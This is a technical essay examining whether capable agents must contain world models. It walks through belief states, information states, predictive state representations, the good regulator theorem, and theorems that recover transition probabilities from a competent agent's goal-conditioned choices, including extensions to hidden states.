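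An operator of the two-part machine who ignores the products could keep the same kind of record. After seven cycles with a new machine, her notebook would say "new, seven cycles ago", and her only update rule would be to add one each cycle. The notebook would be identical for breakdown rates of 10% and 30%, although the correct belief is about (0.23, 0.50, 0.27) at the first rate and about (0.01, 0.15, 0.84) at the second.

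She can also find a good schedule without knowing the breakdown rate. Suppose that stopping to inspect takes one cycle and that she inspects after a fixed number of runs. At a breakdown rate of 10%, the best number is seven, which earns about 0.422 per cycle, while six earns 0.419 and eight earns 0.421. She could try several numbers, and choosing one next to the best would barely reduce her earnings. This example is harder to dismiss than the tiger counter, because the hidden state changes all the time and the whole problem is to keep track of it.

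The step from "uses beliefs" to "knows the dynamics" also fails, because the part of an agent that uses beliefs can be separate from the part that computes them. Kaelbling and colleagues divide an agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which maps beliefs to actions. Someone could replace the estimator with an outside source of the same beliefs, as in the *Belief-State Engine* experiment, where a separate program did the calculation for a language model. The policy would still use beliefs, and would still act optimally if it did before, but it wouldn't contain T or O. If the estimator is part of the agent and gives exact updates for every belief, then the agent usually does contain the dynamics, as the matrix calculation for belief updates showed. Supporting that conclusion requires evidence about the agent's update rule.

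### Two published equations of belief with world model

In *CoEx*, Kim and Hwang (2025) built a language-model agent that plays text games and does simulated household tasks. They write that a belief state is "functionally equivalent" to the world model of such an agent. They define a world model as a mechanism for estimating the task-relevant state of the world, so the claim is nearly true by definition and implies nothing about dynamics.

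In their abstract, they also use "world model" to mean the language model itself, with the knowledge it acquired in pretraining, and they complain that it stays static while the world changes. General knowledge of how doors and lamps work is different from a record of where the lamp is now.

The agent's belief state contains information about both the current state and the dynamics. In an example from the game *Zork1*, the memory places the agent in the living room with a brown sack and a clove of garlic, and lists a trap door in the same room. These entries describe the current state. Another entry records that trying to go north produced an error, which may mean a dead end, and this is a small piece of knowledge about dynamics. Kim and Hwang's decision to store both in one memory is sensible, but POMDP theory doesn't imply that a belief state contains both.

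Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, is more careful. (This is Keon Woo Kim, not the Kim of *CoEx*.) Kim's first proposition is that "Exact belief-state sufficiency subsumes prediction and control" under standard assumptions, which Kim lists and which include known transition, observation and reward models. With those models, the proposition is correct, and the proof above covers the control part. It also holds for any reward defined on the hidden state, so the same belief would still be sufficient if the agent's goals changed.

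A belief gives an accurate forecast only when combined with the right dynamics. With a belief of (1, 0, 0), the next product will be good with probability 0.9025 if parts break 10% of the time, but 0.7225 if they break 30% of the time. The belief is a sufficient statistic in both cases, since no further detail from the past would improve a forecast made with the right dynamics. Kim separately states that a model trained only to predict recorded events may not show what other actions would have done.

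### Weaker and stronger summaries

A belief is one of many summaries of the history that an agent could use. Theorists have defined several others, which differ in what an agent must be able to predict from them.

The weakest requirement considered here is that the summary determines the optimal value of every action. For example, a traveller hears at the entrance to a long corridor whether to turn left or right at the far end. While she walks, her options have the same values whichever message she heard, so the summary may be the same for both histories until she reaches the junction, where it must differ. The definition allows this because the summary can be calculated from the complete history at each step. But if she carried only a summary that was the same for both histories, she would reach the junction without the message.

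An information state avoids this problem. Subramanian and colleagues (2022), whose treatment Mahajan's notes follow, require that a summary z be enough to predict, for each action, the expected reward and the probabilities of its own next value. In the corridor, the summary's value at the junction depends on which message the traveller heard, so the summary must already differ one step earlier. The same reasoning applies to each step before that, back to the entrance.

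Any information state z supports optimal control. The proof for beliefs still works with z in place of b, because it uses only the fact that b determines the expected reward and the distribution of the next b. The theorems for beliefs and for complete histories are therefore special cases.

An information state can contain much less than a belief. In another of Mahajan's exercises, a system moves along a line of positions from −L to L, and the costs and transition probabilities stay the same if every position switches sign. The distance from the centre is then an information state, so an agent that tracks only the distance can act optimally without knowing which side it is on. Even a perfect model of how the distance changes isn't enough to work out the full transition table unless the symmetry is also known.

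The requirement can also hold only approximately. Suppose the predicted reward is never off by more than ε, and errors in predicting the next summary never change the expected future value by more than δ. Errors accumulate over time, but discounting limits their total, so the calculated value of an action is off by at most (ε + γδ)/(1 − γ). The resulting policy loses at most twice that. With ε and δ both at 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.95, the bound on the loss is 7.8, which is loose for a game worth 19.4.

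Which summary is enough also depends on the goal. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) defines an approximate information state for a controller that guards against the worst possible outcome. This summary only has to preserve, to within ε, which combinations of cost and next summary are possible. It can discard how likely they are, so this kind of agent doesn't need a probability distribution.

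A stronger requirement is that the summary be enough to predict the next observation, and that the agent be able to update it using only its current value, the action and the new observation. A summary that meets both conditions is also enough to predict its own next value, since each possible observation leads to a known update. But it must now include details that don't affect reward. If a radio in the factory plays songs in a predictable order, an operator's information state can ignore the radio, while a summary that predicts observations must keep track of the song.

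As Kim points out, a summary that predicts observations is not enough for control unless it also predicts reward. Suppose a hidden switch sends good products to a customer who pays 2 instead of 1. The operator remembers flipping it, but nothing she later sees depends on it. Two histories that differ only in whether she flipped the switch lead to identical predictions for every future observation. But the switch changes how much a working machine is worth, and so whether she should pay for a replacement.

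*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar division to sort existing methods for training agents into self-predictive and observation-predictive ones. In the definitions, "enough to predict" means that a correct prediction rule exists, not that the agent has it. The operator's notebook, for example, is enough to predict the next product, but only for somebody who knows the breakdown rate. A self-predictive method goes further by training a network to make the prediction, so the agent does acquire a model of how its summary changes. That model covers only the dynamics that the summary preserves and the actions in the training data.

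### Do predictive states remove the distinction?

Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed predictive state representations in 2001. In this theory, a test is a sequence of actions together with observations that might follow. The agent's predictive state lists the probabilities of a few core tests, chosen so that they determine the probability of every other test. In the standard linear version, an environment with n hidden states never needs more than n core tests, and any other prediction is a weighted sum of the core probabilities, with fixed weights.

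Someone could object that this removes the distinction between tracking and dynamics. A predictive state determines what the agent would observe under every sequence of actions, including sequences it would never choose, which sounds like a world model. The representation also has no hidden states, so there are no separate tables T and O that the agent could fail to know.

The tiger problem shows the flaw in this. Let p be the probability of hearing the tiger on the left if the agent listens now. If listening is accurate with probability 0.85, hearing the tiger on the left once raises p from 0.5 to 0.745. But p would also be 0.745 if the agent were certain the tiger was on the left and listening were accurate with probability 0.745, so the same predictive state fits two environments with different dynamics.

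The difference is in the update. At an accuracy of 0.85, a sound from the left changes p to

p′ = 1 − 0.1275/p

which gives 0.829 after a second sound from the left. In the other environment, p stays at 0.745. The number 0.1275 is 0.85 × 0.15, so anyone who knows the update rule can work out the accuracy, up to which sound goes with which side. It stays the same throughout the game, while p changes with almost every sound. The fixed weights and update rules play the part that T and O play in a POMDP.

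Predictions about untaken actions also tend to end up in the fixed part. If an operator replaces both parts, runs a cycle and examines the product, the product will be good with probability 0.9025, whatever happened before. This probability therefore doesn't help tell histories apart, and an agent that knows it stores it in its weights rather than in its current state.

The objection does work against an agent that keeps a list of the probabilities of all possible tests. At even odds, the list would give 0.5 for one sound from the left and 0.3725 for two in a row, and only an accuracy of 0.85 (or 0.15, with the sides swapped) produces both numbers. In general, dividing the probability of a longer test by that of its opening part gives a prediction from a later history, so the full list determines the dynamics of everything the agent can still reach, but it has no information about places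 the agent can't get back to. The list is infinite, though, so a real agent has to generate it from the weights and the core probabilities.

### The good regulator theorem

Writers often cite Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) as proof that agents need models, but the theorem is much weaker than the title suggests.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The best regulators make the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of these regulators gives one fixed response to each state. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state in two ways that led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome was already more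 common overall. So the best regulators only mix responses to a state when those responses lead to the same outcome, and they lose nothing by settling on one.

The "model" in the title is this rule from states to responses, so a rule that always gives the same response counts as a model. Suppose the outcome is the number of broken parts after the operator acts. If she replaces both parts every time, without looking at the machine, the outcome is always zero and its entropy is as low as it can be. The entropy would be just as low if she broke both parts every time, since the outcome would always be two. Nayebi describes constant policies as the theorem's classic pitfall, saying they can be enough for immediate control but not for goals that take many coordinated steps.

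Francis and Wonham's internal model principle (1976), a theorem in linear control theory, does concern dynamics. It shows that a controller must include a copy of the process that generates a disturbance if it is to keep cancelling that disturbance even when the controlled system changes slightly. This is much closer to what people want from the good regulator theorem, but it covers only a specific class of systems and requires a model only of the disturbance.

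John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a repair in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). His regulator sees only partial evidence about the system. It must store a memory before it learns which task it will face, and it then acts on the memory and the task. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal action differs between two pieces of evidence exactly when they justify different probabilities for the state of the system.

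To see why, suppose the operator has to write a note about her machine before someone offers her a bet that it has a fault. If a stake of 1 returns 4 when she wins, she should accept if the probability of a fault is 40% and refuse if it is 10%. For any two different probabilities, there are odds at which she should accept with one and refuse with the other. If she might be offered a bet on any hidden state at any odds, her note has to be different for each belief she could hold.

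Wentworth's result therefore supplies the step from "can use beliefs" to "must use beliefs" that the classical theorem lacks, provided the agent faces many tasks with one memory. That memory could still be a code instead of a list of probabilities. It must preserve the agent's evidence about the system's state, so it must track that state. It must carry information about the breakdown rate only if the rate is one of the unknowns the operator might have to bet on.

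## Theorems that recover the dynamics from a capable agent's choices

Wentworth's operator had to track her machine's state because someone might offer her a bet on it. If the bets were about how the machine changes from one cycle to the next, she would need to know something about its breakdown rate to do well, and anyone who watched her choices could work out that rate. Richens and colleagues turned an idea of this kind into a theorem. Their theorem is probably the best available argument that capable agents must know how their environments work.

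### A bet on one transition

In the theorem, the agent sees the state of its environment at every step. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal instead of rewards. A goal consists of sub-goals to complete in order, such as "take this action now", "be in this state at the next step" or "reach this state eventually". A goal can also include alternative sequences, and the agent only needs to complete one of them. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

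The agent must be a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, a rule that always picks the same action for the same history and goal. Its failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 54% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 60% of the time.

The two-part machine fits these assumptions if it has a reliable gauge. Suppose an observer wants to know the probability that a run starting with no broken parts ends with exactly one. The true value is 0.18. The observer gives the operator the goal of running the machine 50 times, starting each run with no broken parts and replacing parts between runs whenever something breaks. The goal also requires that at most k of the 50 runs end with exactly one broken part if her first action is to run the machine,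 and more than k if her first action is to replace both parts.

Her first action only registers which way she is betting. She can't influence how a run turns out, and she can always get back to zero broken parts. Richens and colleagues use these facts to prove that her best chance of winning each bet is a binomial probability, the same as for counting heads in 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads 18% of the time.

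| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.300 | 0.700 | Replace |
| 8 | 0.442 | 0.558 | Replace |
| 9 | 0.588 | 0.412 | Run |
| 10 | 0.719 | 0.281 | Run |

An operator who always takes the better bet switches when k reaches 9, which gives an estimate of 9/50, or 0.18. A perfect agent always switches at the median number of successes, which is within one of the average, so 50 tries give the probability to within 0.02. The observer can repeat this for every other starting state, action and outcome to complete the transition table.

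The observer needs only the agent's first action for each goal, with no data from the machine and no access to the agent's internals. The procedure is the same for every agent and environment that satisfies the assumptions. The observer can infer the breakdown rate from the operator's answers, but not from her belief, which just matches the gauge.

The procedure also recovers the effects of actions that a sensible agent avoids. Replacing both parts of a working machine wastes money, but the observer can set a goal that requires doing it 50 times. The theorem covers such actions because it assumes that the agent is good at goals that require them.

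### How much competence the theorem needs

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Each try uses two sub-goals, one for reaching the starting state and taking the action, and one for landing on the right outcome. The first action uses one more, so 50 tries make a goal of depth 101. With P = 0.5 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.071 for a perfect agent and 0.10 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5.

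These bounds are fairly loose. If the operator's failure rate is at most 0.5, she can't take a bet that is less than half as likely to succeed as the other one. In the table above, she must bet on "more than k" when k is 7 or less and on "at most k" when k is 10 or more. She may switch at 8, 9 or 10, so the estimate is between 0.16 and 0.20, while the formula allows an error of 0.077. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, she has to switch somewhere between 5 and 13, which puts the estimate between 0.10 and 0.26. The choices of an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as possible still reveal roughly how often the machine breaks, because when k is far from the middle, the worse bet is almost certain to fail.

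For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. But as Richens and colleagues point out, at any fixed depth there are rare transitions that the agent needn't know about. The chance that both parts of the machine break in a single run is 0.01. In 50 runs there is a 60.5% chance that this never happens, so the best bet for k = 0 is "at most 0", and the estimate is zero. With 50 tries, a perfect agent gives the same answers for any probability below about 1.4% as it does for an impossibility. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting a world model from a capable agent to check whether its plans are safe, but a model extracted with bets of this depth would miss a 1% chance of an explosion.

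### Which goals do the work

Under the theorem, whether competence requires a world model depends more on the kind of goals than on their number. In any environment that meets the assumptions, an agent that picks its actions at random will eventually reach any given state with probability 1, because it has unlimited attempts. It is therefore perfectly competent at every goal of the form "reach this state eventually" without knowing anything about the environment.

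Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate goals, such as "be in one of these states at the next step". An optimal agent of this kind needs to know the best action for each state and each set of target states. A list of these actions gives no bound on any single transition probability. To prove this, they consider an environment where all actions have the same effects. Every action is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so any list is compatible with any value between 0 and 1.

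The list still gives some information. If an optimal operator with one broken part replaces both parts when asked to have none broken at the next step, then replacing must be at least as likely to achieve this as running the machine. Her policy contains such comparisons between actions, but not the probabilities themselves.

The 50-run bets do yield numbers because they compare the probability of an event with the probability of its opposite. The two add up to 1, so the larger must be above 1/2. An immediate goal compares the probabilities of success under two different actions. These need not add up to 1, so knowing which is larger leaves both values unknown.

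Agents trained for a single reward also reveal far less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that fully observes its environment and follows the best policy for one reward, which depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere. The paper proves that if someone initially treats all transition tables as equally likely, learning the agent's policy gives them information equal, in bits, to the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. Its companion post, *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, explains why. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy, and the agent has to choose the right action in every state to follow it.

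For 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits. The transition table has 1,900 independent entries, so the policy carries an average of about a fortieth of a bit per entry. A switching point in a 50-try bet has 51 possible values, so it can carry up to 5.7 bits about a single entry. The policy for one reward contains some knowledge of the dynamics, much as the tiger counter did, but not enough to rebuild the table.

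### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents for each length of random exploration, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They used simpler bets than those in the proof, such as having the agent choose between making a transition happen 50 times in a row and making it fail to happen k times in a row.

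For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 when the goals had a maximum depth of 10, 0.034 at a depth of 50 and 0.031 at 600. For agents with 500 steps, it was still 0.155 at a depth of 600.

All of the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about them. The procedure still worked well on average, and its average error fell at about the rate that the theorem gives for the worst case as agents became able to pursue deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4%. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the procedure, because real agents will surely fail completely at some goals too.

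But the agents in this experiment were model-based. Each one built a transition table from its own experience and planned with it, though the procedure had no access to that table. The remaining errors are about what you would expect from the agents' own data. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times on average, and an estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model that an agent has, but it provides no evidence about whether agents trained without a model become competent enough for the theorem to apply.

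### Agents that are good at only some things

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that one failure rate holds for all goals. An agent that badly misjudges a single transition can have a worst-case failure rate close to 1, even if that transition never matters for anything it does. They also prove that if an imperfect agent chooses actions based only on the current state and the goal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for all goals as the depth increases without limit.

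This is a problem for the claim that a deep enough test will recover an arbitrarily accurate model from any agent with δ below 1, since the agent may stop meeting the assumption before the test is deep enough. Lu and colleagues conclude that no imperfect agent can be universal, but the proof supports only a narrower claim. Goals that involve counting require memory, and Richens and colleagues allow the agent's choice to depend on its whole history.

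Lu and colleagues propose certifying one transition at a time. If the agent's failure rate is low on bets about a particular transition, its choices determine the probability of that transition, even if it does badly elsewhere. When the failure rate is small, their bound on the error is much tighter than the older one. In one example with n = 100, they put the older bound at 5.3 percentage points and their own at 0.67. The advantage disappears for weaker agents. With P = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.2, their formula gives about 9 percentage points and the older one about 8.

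They tried this in a maze with 625 cells, using agents that again planned with an explicit model. They put a key and a door at transitions that their procedure had certified, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but often got stuck in loops when its goal was to write on the paper.

However, the procedure decides which transitions to certify by checking the agent's choices against the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues suggest getting this from a simulator or logged data, and hope to remove the requirement later. For now, an observer has to know the probability already, at least approximately, and learns only whether the agent's choices are consistent with it.

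The original theorem has a similar difficulty in practice. Its guarantee depends on δ, and the obvious way to measure δ is to let the agent pursue the goals and see how often it succeeds. But the agent tries the transition up to 50 times in each attempt, so the observer could estimate the transition's probability by counting outcomes. The theorem is most useful to an observer who has some other reason to believe the agent is competent.

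Without such a reason, the procedure can return a badly wrong answer. An operator who thinks that parts break 30% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, expects 42% of runs to end with exactly one broken part. She switches at k = 21, and the procedure returns 0.42 instead of 0.18. Lu and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent does badly at a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false environment in which the same choices count as competent. Richens and colleagues show that the procedure recovers an agent's own opinion of the dynamics if its choices are nearly optimal according to that opinion, but this assumes that the agent has such an opinion.

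Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, relax the theorem in another way in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). They define an affordance as a state paired with an action that does what the agent intends in that state. A robot hand next to a block affords picking it up, but a hand across the room doesn't. They assume the agent is competent at tasks built from its affordances, but its regret may exceed a limit on some tasks, as long as the probability of this on any given task is small. They prove that the agent's policy then encodes a partial world model, which need only cover the affordances. With 50 tries, a regret limit of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the probability that an estimate is off by more than 0.18 is below 3%.

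This result is closer to what we should expect of real agents. If an operator's tasks never involve replacing parts blindly, her policy may contain no information about blind replacement for an observer to recover.

The proof also assumes that the agent's failures on different tasks are independent, which seems doubtful. The operator who believes 0.42 instead of 0.18 makes the wrong choice for every k from 9 to 20, and that one false belief causes all of those mistakes. Khetarpal and colleagues' experiments don't test this assumption, because they use a language model directly to predict the effects of actions on blocks and don't extract a model from a policy. They show that searching for a plan goes better when the language model considers only afforded actions.

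### Transition tables without causes

A complete transition table may not contain everything an agent needs. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently large set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues compare this with the result for agents that pursue new goals in the same environment, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge.

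Suppose the two parts of a different machine always break together, with a 5% chance per run. Part A may shatter and wreck part B, or B may shatter and wreck A. The transition table is the same in both cases, and it is all an operator needs to choose the best action for any goal. Then somebody fits an unbreakable part A. If A was the cause, B is now safe, but if B was the cause, it will go on breaking as often as before. An operator who knew only the old table couldn't predict which would happen.

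"Knowing the dynamics" could mean at least two things. The theorem about goals recovers the effects of the available actions in the environment as it is, but not what would happen if the mechanism changed.

### Does the agent have the model?

Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows in any deeper sense. This leaves open whether the agent itself has the model that an outsider can extract with well-chosen questions.

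Suppose an operator has a card that lists which first action to take for each value of k and each combination of starting state, action and outcome. She doesn't know why the answers are right, but an observer can still use her answers to recover the whole transition table.

She arguably has a world model, because the information must come from her card. The observer's procedure was fixed in advance and contains nothing about this machine. If the breakdown rate were 30%, the same card would make her fail. Decoding the tiger counter was different because the hearing accuracy came from the researcher's records. Richens and colleagues make the same comparison with methods that look for models inside networks by fitting a decoder to known states, where it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the decoder or both.

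The case against is that she can't do much with the card. If someone asks her how likely both parts are to survive three more runs, the card doesn't list the answer. The observer can recover the survival probability of 0.81 and cube it to get 0.53, but then the observer is doing part of the work of turning the card into predictions.

I think the case against is weaker than it looks, at least as an objection to saying that she has the information.

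The card's yes-or-no answers can be condensed into one switching point for each combination, which gives 36 numbers for this machine. These numbers are the transition table, written in fiftieths. An agent that stored them would have a world model by almost anyone's definition. An agent that stored the separate answers would have the same information in a less convenient form, and under the definition used here it would also have a world model.

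The theorem can't settle whether the agent can use the information for anything else, because it treats the policy as a given function from goals to actions, whatever mechanism produces it. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* similarly holds that information in an agent's actions presumably has some counterpart inside the agent, but that this falls far short of showing an internal structure that deserves to be called a world model.

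There is one reason to expect the agent to have more than a card of stored answers. The proof needs only a small set of bets, but the theorem is stated for agents that are competent at all goals up to depth n, which are too numerous for any physical agent to store a separate answer for each. The agent would have to compute most of its answers, and a shared store of transition probabilities is an obvious thing to compute them from. This is a plausibility argument and not part of the theorem.

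The converse doesn't hold either. An agent might know the dynamics very well but plan badly, and so fail the competence assumption, and the procedure might then fail to recover that knowledge.

### "No model-free path"

Richens and colleagues head one part of their discussion "No model-free path to general agents". The conference version of their paper is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), while the longer version has "contain" instead of "need" in its title. The poster for the conference version includes the phrases "No model-free path to AGI" and "Agents = World models".

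The heading is justified as a claim about information, because no training method can produce an agent with the assumed competence whose policy doesn't encode the dynamics. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and model-free methods have appealed to people partly because they hoped to avoid the difficulty of learning one. If the dynamics of some domain are too hard to learn, the theorem rules out getting this kind of competence there by another method.

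The theorem doesn't imply that agents should be built with explicit world models. It applies to model-free agents as much as to any others, so if model-free training produces a competent agent, it has also produced a world model. Richens and colleagues give other reasons to prefer explicit models, such as learning from less data and being easier to inspect, but the theorem neither supports nor undermines these engineering claims. "Agents = World models" is too strong even by their own results, since their second theorem describes optimal agents with immediate goals, which don't need transition probabilities.

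The agent also has to place its bet with its first action, before it has tried anything. Suppose an operator who knows nothing about a machine may run it a few hundred times and count the breakages before she bets. She can then bet well. Her policy at the start contains a way of learning about machines, but she learns the facts about this machine later, through her history. Many people would call her a capable general agent, but she doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption when she begins. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will need to learn as they go in domains where nobody can work out the dynamics beforehand.

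The theorem covers only environments that the agent can observe fully, so it gives no evidence about whether agents track hidden states. Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be as flexible when it can't observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments with hidden states and to agents that choose partly at random. The model recovered from a partly random agent's choices is less accurate.

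## Theorems about what agents must know when the state is hidden

Richens and colleagues left open what a capable agent must know when it can't see the full state of its environment. Their procedure works on the two-part machine because each bet concerns a single entry of the transition table. The observer asks about runs that start with no broken parts, and a gauge shows when such a run begins. Without the gauge, Nayebi points out, the chance of winning a bet is an average over all the hidden states that fit what the agent has seen.

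Suppose the operator can only examine products. The next product will be good with probability 0.9025 if both parts work now, 0.475 if one is broken and 0.25 if both are broken. If her choices show that she puts the chance at 0.475, she may be certain that exactly one part is broken, or she may think there is a 34% chance that both work and a 66% chance that both are broken. Her estimate depends on what she knows about the machine's present condition and about machines of this kind, and an observer can't separate the two from a single number.

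*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) recovers transition probabilities from an agent's estimates of how much reward its actions will bring, but it doesn't cover POMDPs, where the state is hidden. Three other papers do, and they reach different conclusions, mainly because they give the agent different kinds of goals.

### Goals about the true state

Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* first deals with agents that choose partly at random, which can be hard to interpret. For example, an operator who answers every 50-run bet by tossing a fair coin wins half the time, whatever the breakdown rate is. Even the best strategy wins with probability at most 1, so her failure rate relative to it is at most 0.5, but her choices contain no information about the machine.

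Cifuentes therefore assumes a failure rate δ below 1/2. He proves that an observer who asks about n tries can recover a transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)L / n) + 2L / (3n) + 1/n, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

L grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2. If one run breaks exactly one part with probability 0.18, then with 50 tries and a failure rate of 0.4, the formula allows an error of 0.147. The original formula for deterministic agents allows 0.070.

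Working through the bets directly also shows that randomizing makes the estimate less precise. A deterministic operator with a failure rate of 0.4 has to switch from "more than k" to "at most k" when k is 8, 9 or 10. An operator who randomizes her answers has to favour the better bet only when it is more than five times as likely to win as the other. She may start favouring "at most k" at any k from 6 to 12, so the estimate could be as low as 0.12 or as high as 0.24.

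The 50-run bets are also more elaborate than necessary. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents that see the state. The observer can ask the operator to choose between one run that ends with exactly one broken part, which has probability 0.18, and a streak of s runs that all end some other way. A streak of eight has probability 0.204 and a streak of nine has probability 0.168, so a perfect operator chooses the streak at eight but not at nine. From those two choices, the observer can infer that the probability of exactly one broken part is between 0.176 and 0.188.

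Cifuentes then hides the state, so the agent sees only observations. Its goals still refer to the true states, as they do for Richens and colleagues, and he proves that the bound above still holds.

To see why, imagine a sealed machine with no gauge, whose products drop into a crate that nobody opens. The operator can only run it or replace both parts. She has to bet on whether at most k of the first 50 runs that start with no broken parts will end with exactly one broken part. She places the bet with her first action and then picks every later action at random. Her random replacements keep returning the machine to the state with no broken parts. Each run from that state breaks exactly one part with probability 0.18, whether or not she knows that the run is one of the 50. The number of the 50 runs that end with exactly one broken part therefore has the same binomial distribution as before,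 and she wins as often as an operator with a gauge could.

Acting at random after the first action is therefore optimal. To choose the first action, the operator needs to know only the number 0.18 and how to work out which side of the bet is more likely. She doesn't need a belief about the machine, a count of her past runs or any observation. Cifuentes's theorem is about dynamics, but it recovers only the transition probabilities and not the observation probabilities. The latter cancel out in the proof, so an operator who had no idea what a defective product indicates could place these bets perfectly.

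Randomness can also substitute for memory in other ways. Cifuentes describes an environment with three states, where the first two look identical and reaching the third requires two different actions. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action never reaches the third state, while one that picks its actions at random reaches it with probability 1.

He calls the result somewhat counterintuitive, because it holds even if every state looks the same. An agent can achieve one of these goals without ever finding out. He also notes that acting at random is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and that the theorem may fail if delays are penalized. Tracking the sealed machine's condition would save actions. The random operator needs about 120 actions on average to complete the 50 runs. One who counts her runs and replaces both parts after every third run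 needs about 80, and one with a gauge needs about 60.

Cifuentes assumes competence at all goals of a given depth, not just at the bets used in his proof. In the tiger problem, one such goal is to open a door, listen once, and then open whichever door the tiger is not behind. The first opening puts the tiger behind a random door, so an agent that follows the sound succeeds with probability 0.85. An agent that ignores the sound succeeds with probability 0.5, which is a failure rate of 0.41 relative to the first agent. If the assumed failure rate is below that, the agent must react to what it hears. His assumption therefore requires some tracking in environments like this one. His proof doesn't use this requirement, and an observer who asked only the 50-run questions would see no sign of the tracking.

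His most important remark concerns goals stated in terms of observations. If every state produces the same observation, the transition probabilities don't affect which policies are optimal for such goals, so nobody can recover those probabilities from a policy. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover from policies for such goals in less extreme cases.

### Bets on future observations

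Nayebi uses goals about observations. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and an event that might occur in the resulting observations, such as "listen twice and hear the tiger on the left both times". The agent reports whether the event will occur, the environment then carries out the actions regardless of the report, and the agent wins if its report was right.

The regret for a bet is the share of the best possible chance of winning that the agent gives up. If the event has probability 0.8, always saying yes wins 80% of the time and always saying no wins 20%, so always saying no has a regret of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. An agent that says no a tenth of the time has a regret of 0.075. Nayebi assumes a limit on the average regret over many histories and tests, while the original theorem assumes a limit on the worst case. This makes the premise more realistic, since every agent that Richens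 and colleagues trained failed completely at some goals. Nayebi proves a version of their theorem for visible states under this weaker premise. His bound on the average error falls as the goals get deeper, but never below the average regret.

These bets test prediction fairly directly, so it isn't surprising that an agent that does well at them contains predictions. Nayebi replies that any agent can commit to one of two incompatible plans before it acts, which reveals a prediction in much the same way. For example, an operator who decides whether to pay for an examination is in effect betting on what she will find. Nayebi also accepts that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

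Low average regret limits how often the agent can be wrong about lopsided bets. Suppose that half of the bets are lopsided, meaning that the event is at least 80% likely or at most 20% likely, and that the average regret is 0.03. Each wrong answer to a lopsided bet has a regret of at least 0.75, so the agent answers at most 8% of the lopsided bets wrongly. Nayebi also requires both kinds of lopsided bet to occur reasonably often. Otherwise an operator who only had to predict the first product of a new machine could say "good" every time without considering the machine's condition.

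He describes the ability to get these answers right as "a minimal, decision-relevant notion of a predictive world model". This notion is very minimal if the bets are simple. If they concern only the next sound in the tiger problem, an agent with the counter can bet on whichever side leads. It has to know that its hearing is right more often than not, but not that the accuracy is 0.85.

### Why yes-or-no bets may not reveal the probabilities

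Nayebi proves that even perfect answers to these fair bets don't always reveal the probabilities behind them. His example amounts to a box with a lamp that starts dark. After the agent's first action, the lamp turns green or red and keeps that colour forever, whatever the agent does. It turns green with a probability r greater than one half.

Only two futures are possible, all green or all red. The best answer to any bet is therefore yes if the event includes the all-green future and no otherwise. This rule is the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so an observer who sees only the agent's answers learns only that green is more likely than red.

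In Nayebi's version, the lamp's colour is fixed before the agent acts, so the two boxes have the same transition and observation tables and differ only in their starting probabilities. The missing information is about the agent's current situation. If a random first transition determined the colour instead, the same argument would show that the agent could be missing a fact about the dynamics.

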